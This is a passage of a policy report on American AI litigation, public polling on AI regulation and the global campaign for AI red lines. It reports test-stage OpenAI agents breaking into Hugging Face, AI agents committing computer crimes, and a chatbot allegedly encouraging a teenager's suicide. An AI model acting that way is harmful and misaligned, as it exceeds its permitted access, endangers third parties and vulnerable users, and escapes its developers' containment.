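The question never reached a jury or an appeals court. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies had by then stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change it announced in October 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed a good deal to that change, though the company also faced a federal inquiry and a Senate bill to ban such services for minors.

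*Raine v. OpenAI* followed in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had broken its terms of use. It introduced parental controls about a month after the family sued.

Many more cases followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four new private injury suits on 14 October 2026, in addition to a dozen that the same advocacy organisation, Tech Justice Law, had already filed in California. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California's courts are handling many of the earlier cases in a single coordinated proceeding.

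Families have therefore changed how companies treat children without winning a verdict. They have also helped change the law. Garcia campaigned for the companion chatbot statute that California enacted in 2025. But damages are a weak deterrent against the much larger harms that safety advocates fear, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and in the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to sue. If a developer takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company could pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is only $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

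### Suits over safety claims

State attorneys general have used consumer protection law to challenge what OpenAI says about its products. Eight of them, seven Republicans and a Democrat, filed coordinated suits on 14 October 2026 in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds, particularly to parents. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data.

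These complaints mostly concern harm to individual users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions or suicide. But they also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. An attorney general who starts with child safety can therefore end up examining how a company contains its experimental models.

Under a law against deception, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The state frontier AI laws partly correct for this. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they cannot protect themselves by staying silent, and a prosecutor can compare what they publish with their conduct.

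### Two attempts to restrain developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They cite recent cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also accuses the companies of spreading the means to make biological weapons.

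A judge seems unlikely to grant this request, which would impose a stricter limit than any American legislature has. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Private plaintiffs who sue over a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares, must have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. California's rules are more generous than the federal ones in one respect, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may count money it spent counteracting an unfair practice as a loss. The nonprofits might establish standing that way. They would still have to convince a judge to halt the main business of five companies over a danger whose size experts dispute, even though a narrower order might be enough.

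Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court four days later, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His suit has a better chance, partly because an attorney general does not have to show an injury under either law. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to those practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them.

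OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to its published reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards. The first point is a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it does little to rebut the charge, and the case for a court order is arguably stronger if every lab has the problem.

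The possible fines are hard to predict because they depend on how a judge counts violations. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. If a judge counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents once against both, the total would be $265,000. If the judge instead counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each deceptive communication about pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation.

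Public nuisance is also an unpredictable claim. California cities and counties used it against lead paint manufacturers, which settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, finding that the state had extended nuisance law too far. In OpenAI's case, an injunction would matter more than money, because a judge could require specific containment measures and keep checking on them. Both San Francisco cases were only weeks old in early December.

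### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity. To raise money, it later set up a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. This alarmed safety advocates because the nonprofit's board had a legal duty to the mission rather than to investors.

Few of the critics could sue, because the state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purpose and members of the public have no standing to do so. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, argued in *Musk v. OpenAI* that its leaders had betrayed the purpose of his donations. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial. In May 2026 a jury rejected the $150 billion suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

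Advocates took part through amicus briefs, which let outsiders without standing present arguments to a court. Encode Justice, a sponsor of California's frontier AI bills, filed one supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed another in April 2025. That month, a group of former employees, academics and nonprofits also wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, asking them to keep the nonprofit in charge.

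The attorneys general got much of what the advocates wanted, and without a trial. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after talks with both offices. In October 2025 they allowed a revised restructuring on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
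- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

No state frontier law gives anyone outside a company's management a comparable power to stop a release. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The power to stop a release also does little about models still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company thirteen months after accepting these terms.

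The case also put pressure on some of the advocates. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Encode's general counsel said the company had also demanded private messages about SB 53. A group with a handful of staff may have to stop other work to answer such a demand.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic went to court over limits it had set on the military use of Claude. Its $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario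 Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The results conflicted. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI.

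On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority's main reason was a fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

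Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The San Francisco ruling gives developers some protection when they argue publicly for restraint, but it does not require the government to buy from them. The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to treat a developer's ability to enforce such limits as a security risk in itself. Other developers with military contracts have reason to avoid a similar dispute, so the case may discourage them from setting their own limits. If a law imposed the same limits on every supplier, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching to another.

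### Challenges to state AI laws

Opponents of regulation can use the courts as readily as its supporters. On 9 April 2026, Musk's xAI sued Colorado over a law that required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law was due to take effect that June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses.

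Opponents could also use two of these arguments against frontier AI laws. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that, even if Congress has passed no law, states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this inference the dormant commerce clause. ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* describes xAI's complaint that Colorado was trying to regulate conduct outside its borders.

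The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Court rejected the producers' challenge and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois treat developers alike wherever they are based, so they should survive a similar challenge unless the burden they place on interstate commerce is clearly excessive.

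The First Amendment is a greater danger to those laws because it limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI said Colorado would force its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views on diversity and fairness. The frontier laws require companies to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, though they don't dictate what models say. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about a product, but are much more suspicious of rules that make a business give opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

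A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. California could answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of the developer's own product and lets the developer describe the risks in its own words. California's argument seems stronger, though the outcome is uncertain. The duty to report incidents seems most likely to survive a challenge, because those reports describe events and go to the state in confidence.

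### The Justice Department's part

President Trump's December 2025 executive order could not cancel any of these laws by itself. A presidential order can override state law only if it exercises a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has given him none over state AI rules. The Justice Department therefore had to persuade judges to strike the laws down.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado on 24 April 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. Its equal protection argument, according to the department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), was that the law pushed companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while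 exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases of general public importance, so the judge had to let the department join. The department would need another argument against the frontier laws, which don't concern race or sex.

Three days later a magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* accurately describes this as an order blocking enforcement, but makes it sound as if the state lost on the merits. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause, partly because legislators were expected to rewrite the law. They did so within weeks, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when AI is involved in a decision.

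According to ArcaMax, a task force of companies, labour groups and others had been negotiating the replacement since late 2025, months before xAI sued, so the suit was not the only reason for the retreat. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). xAI never had to comply with the original law, and the agreed pause covers the replacement too. As of mid-November, the docket showed no ruling on whether either version is constitutional.

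In Minnesota, xAI obtained a court order, without the state's agreement, temporarily blocking a law that allows fines against technology companies whose tools let users create fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The trial judge refused to suspend the law (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), but an appeals court blocked it on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order does not settle whether the law is valid, but it shows that a company can delay even a popular kind of AI regulation. A similar order against SB 53 would suspend duties that developers already have to meet.

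### International norms in these cases

The reported claims and rulings in all these cases rest on American law, including product liability, consumer protection, charity law, military procurement and the Constitution. No party or judge is reported to have relied on an international AI norm. A complaint might mention such a norm in passing, but none of the main claims depends on one.

Foreign law indirectly influenced Colorado's 2024 act, which borrowed its basic design from the European Union's AI Act. Legislators had chosen the European approach, so they were free to drop it. *Colorado’s AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) describes how the act's replacement abandoned that model.

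An international red line could still become useful evidence. Lawyers in negligence cases often cite accepted safety standards to show a jury what a reasonable company would have done. If a developer had publicly promised to respect an agreed limit and then crossed it, an attorney general could call the promise deceptive. A red line that was binding in American law could have a more direct effect. The Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "any lawful use" from Anthropic. If the law had banned a particular military use, the clause would not have covered it, and Anthropic would not have needed a contract term to forbid it.

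## Opinion polls as political evidence

An opinion poll has no legal force, so it helps a campaign only if it changes what legislators or candidates do. AI safety advocates have had favourable polls since at least 2023, when a survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development. A memo by Public Citizen (2026) collects this result and similar ones. Opponents of regulation also have polls, with very different results.

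### How advocates use polls

Advocates often use polls to persuade legislators that voting for regulation is politically safe. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covers two surveys from early 2026, one of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and the other of 3,969 in eight states, most with competitive Senate races. In each survey, 81 per cent preferred "guardrails", meaning required safety measures, and no more than 8 per cent preferred no regulation.

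Polls can also warn legislators that their constituents oppose a bill. In May 2026, weeks before Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft bill, pollsters surveyed voters in both members' districts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic AI risk, as did 63 per cent of 637 in Trahan's. The two members introduced a narrower bill in July, but it still displaced those laws, so the survey probably had little to do with the narrowing.

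Other polls are meant to get candidates to take up the issue. Public Citizen cites a finding that 76 per cent of voters prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, makes a similar case to Republicans in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Politicians seldom say that a poll led them to run, so it is hard to know whether these polls led anyone to do so.

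In the same Institute for Family Studies survey, voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, concluded that voters want the government to protect them from being taken advantage of, but not to run the industry or hand out cheques.

Advocates also use polls to rebut the claim that regulation is unpopular. In August 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told KQED that protection from AI was "polling at astronomical rates". In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), Common Sense Media urged senators to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Its poll of 1,022 voters found 59 per cent opposed to the moratorium (*New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI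 laws*, 2025). *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported a survey of 763 voters taken two weeks before the Senate removed the moratorium. These polls made it easier for Republicans to vote against the moratorium, though many had their own reasons to do so.

Polls had less effect on Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, during the second attempt at preemption. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* describes a poll in which 70 per cent of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose preemption. Three days after the poll came out, Jeffries avoided taking a position.

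### What Americans say about AI policy

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure from February. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

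Groups with a stake in the debate have asked more pointed questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence until it is proved safe, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a survey on more than a dozen proposals. TechNet, an industry group, asked mainly about state laws and competition with China in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with a think tank that studies technological competition between countries.

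| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
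| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025; adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop fast |
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | Same survey | Should the US develop AI with many allies, with a few close ones or alone? | 42% many, 19% few, 14% alone |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until proved safe and controllable |
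| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Should the US work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI? (with arguments on both sides) | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025; 1,978 registered voters | How concerned are you that other countries are moving faster on AI, threatening US security and leadership? | 69% very or somewhat concerned |

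These samples differ in quality. AP-NORC, Gallup and Pew recruit their panels at random, so almost any adult could be chosen. The AI Policy Institute uses people who signed up online to take surveys. It weights their answers by age, education, past vote and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how comfortable people are with technology. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. This gives only limited support, because YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers.

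Still, the independent polls match the advocates' polls on the main point. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Faced with a choice, though, most put safety first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's poll about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China.

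International agreements have less support than domestic rules. The AI Policy Institute asked about eight proposals, and shared international standards came last, with 55 per cent in support. Republicans favoured them by 49 to 33. In its question, the institute compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, but also gave the opponents' argument that China would carry on without restrictions. Support might be higher for a red line that China had accepted, but the institute did not test one. Gallup's poll is less relevant because it asked about developing AI with allies, not about limiting it.

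### Different wording, different majorities

Each row of the table below pairs two questions on the same subject. The first SB 1047 poll is from Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), and the second is from the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The second poll on state laws is from the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, and its sample size is from Institute for Family Studies (2026).

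| Subject | One question | Result | Another question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Rosenblatt, 9–12 August 2024, 1,005 likely voters: the bill would create a regulatory agency and expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars; some say companies would leave | 28% support, 46% oppose | AI Policy Institute, 13–14 September 2024, 1,018 likely voters: the bill would require safety protocols and audits; opponents fear harm to open-source AI, supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons | 62% support, 25% oppose |
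| State AI laws | TechNet, November 2025: a single national policy, or 50 states mandating their own? | 71% national, 29% states | Institute for Family Studies, November 2025, 1,000 voters: should Congress add a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI? | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: the ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Same survey: the ban, or guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

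The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Rosenblatt's poll shortly before the final votes on SB 1047. The American Prospect reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called its question a "push poll", meaning persuasion disguised as a survey. He had good grounds, because the question gave no argument for the bill and emphasised fines on small startups, although SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier question also told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs.

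The AI Policy Institute answered criticism of its polls by writing the September questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who doubted the case for the bill. Support in September was within the range of the Institute's three summer surveys, which The American Prospect gives as 59 per cent in July, 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent later that month. Opposition was 25 per cent, the same as the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported for early August. Ball's involvement therefore seems to have made little difference, which suggests that the support was real. But it was not very firm. When the September survey listed prominent people on each side, including Nancy Pelosi among the opponents, only 48 per cent sided with the bill's supporters and 33 per cent with its critics.

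The results on state laws are easier to reconcile. A voter can want one national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws before it has written one. TechNet's question did not allow for that view and put every respondent on one side or the other. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20 per cent would let states set their own rules, and 16 per cent would not let them regulate AI at all. The Institute presents this as a rejection of preemption, but the largest group might accept a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which preempts state laws in exchange for federal ones.

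The same survey asked about a ban in questions that described it almost identically. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. The Institute interprets the higher figure as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than support for prohibition, which seems right. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence should be careful in citing that figure. They should also be careful with the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64 per cent want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe, because many of those people might accept a weaker measure.

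Summaries of polls can mislead too. TechNet reported in its key findings that 68 per cent of voters think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The poll question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local authorities to write. The AI Policy Institute claimed in a chart heading that every oversight measure it tested had at least 65 per cent support among Republicans, but in its own results, Republican support for government-led safety standards was 61 per cent.

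### Agreement bias and weakly held opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, especially if they have not thought about the subject. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment in which about 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Asking people to choose between two positions reduces this bias.

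The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all come from agree-or-disagree statements, which 82 to 86 per cent of voters agreed with. One statement said that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Respondents who doubted the risk but had no objection to Congress looking into it had to give one answer to both claims. The Institute's other questions on federal oversight, which gave a competing option or opposing arguments, found 59 to 78 per cent support. The proposals themselves may explain some of the gap, since voters give up nothing by supporting an off switch. TechNet also used agree-or-disagree statements for most of its questions about state laws.

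People also give opinions they barely hold. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third offered a view. Questions about audits of frontier developers probably get some answers of this kind.

A "not sure" option helps to identify people without a view. In Pew's February poll, 16 per cent of respondents chose that option. In AP-NORC's poll, 99 per cent chose one of the three main answers. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises the share saying "too quickly" from 63 to 75 per cent. The two polls look almost identical, but they don't establish that opinion stayed the same between February and September.

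Public opinion is least settled on how to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65 per cent thought the government was doing too little about AI, but 33 per cent were unsure whether federal or state government should lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar division in a Fox News poll. Eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, but they disagreed about who should regulate it. A legislator can be fairly confident that voters want something done about AI, but much less confident that they care whether a bill requires an annual audit.

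### Salience

Most voters can support a policy without considering the issue important, and polls that ask only about AI tend to exaggerate how much it matters to them. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, found that 77 per cent of registered voters called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent, but they did not have to rank it against other issues.

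Few voters mention AI when they choose the issue themselves. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy led with 32 per cent, and Iran had 10 per cent. Climate was listed separately in the results at 1 per cent, but AI was not. The "other" category made up 6 per cent, so AI's share was probably no higher than that, though it could be a little higher if the pollsters counted worries about AI and jobs as answers about the economy.

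AI did not become a leading issue later in the year either, despite the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the alarm in Congress that followed. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. AI may still have gained some ground, but Napolitan and Gallup asked different questions, so comparing their results would not reveal a rise from 1 to 4 per cent.

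Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI worsened during 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74 per cent of voters said AI would become a more important political issue, but this prediction does not show what decides their own votes.

AI is a low priority for most voters, so it poses much less risk to a politician than some polls imply. In Obernolte's district, 43 per cent of respondents told Tech Oversight that they would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk. If 300,000 people vote in a district, 43 per cent is 129,000 voters. But most of them already prefer one party and care more about other issues. If one voter in a hundred changed sides over AI, the candidate would lose 3,000 votes, which matters only in a close race.

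Voters who care about AI may not know which party to reward. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Either party could become the more trusted one on AI, but so far neither has much to lose by ignoring the issue.

### From majority support to law

Political scientists have found that American policy follows public opinion only loosely. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the federal government did in the next four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they report that when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. After accounting for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent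 influence.

That last finding is disputed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more often. But neither study gives advocates reason to expect an 80 per cent majority to produce a law.

States do no better on average. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, examined 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion about half the time. The match was better on more salient issues, so AI's low salience is an obstacle to turning majority support into law. Governor Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047 two weeks after the survey written with Ball found 62 per cent support for it. He had little reason to fear a backlash from voters who knew of the bill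 mainly from a pollster's description.

Public opinion has been more useful for blocking preemption, because stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

Legislators may also misjudge what their voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) and found that politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies in their districts. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found similar errors among senior congressional staff, and larger ones among those with more contact with business groups. Neither study concerned AI, but technology companies lobby Congress heavily, so members could easily underestimate support for regulating those companies.

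Accurate polling can sometimes correct legislators' mistakes about what their constituents think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a plan for spending the state's budget surplus, then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those members voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 state legislators an online guide to opinion in their districts, but only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' views.

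The New Mexico legislators may have used the polling they received because it gave them one result about a vote they were about to cast. Tech Oversight's surveys of two members' own districts are closer to that than the AI Policy Institute's toss-up poll, which combined ten districts with an average of 283 respondents each. But Butler and Nickerson were academics with no position on the surplus. A member of Congress who receives a poll from a campaign group, or from TechNet, has good reason to check how the question was worded before trusting the result.

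## International calls for AI red lines and Washington's answer

Americans are less keen on shared international standards than on domestic rules, but some American advocates have asked governments for much more than standards. In September 2025 they joined scientists and former politicians from many countries in calling for an enforceable agreement, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do.

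### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. Its *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

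Several signatories work for companies that an agreement would restrain. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Some of the American signatories had already worked on state legislation, including Encode, the Center for AI Safety, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

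The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They leave the choice of specific red lines to scientists and diplomats and don't endorse any themselves, but their website gives ten examples. Six limit how people use AI, and would forbid giving it control over nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing AI off as human, sexual or manipulative uses involving children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion. The other four limit the systems themselves, and would forbid agents that can attack critical infrastructure, systems that help with weapons of mass destruction, systems that replicate or make major improvements to themselves without human permission, and systems that nobody can shut down.

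Some of these red lines would be much easier to apply than others. Anyone who talks to a chatbot can check whether it identifies itself as one, but a ban on superhuman persuasion would first need an agreed way to measure persuasion. The examples could also fail to cover real accidents. The one on cyberattacks concerns the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, so it might not have covered the agents that OpenAI was still testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

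The organisers argue that an agreement is feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated during the Cold War. That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, since the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is a better precedent because it has an inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

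They also cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller states wrote without the largest military powers. This approach suits frontier AI badly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A treaty signed by every other country would cover the remaining 10 per cent or so. Those countries could keep a dangerous model out of their own markets, but they could not stop anyone from training it in America or China.

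### Progress towards the deadline

The organisers' timetable was more modest than the call. They sought either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement opening them by the end of 2026. Even complete success would have meant only that governments had started to write a treaty, with enforcement still years away.

| Step the organisers proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
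|---|---|
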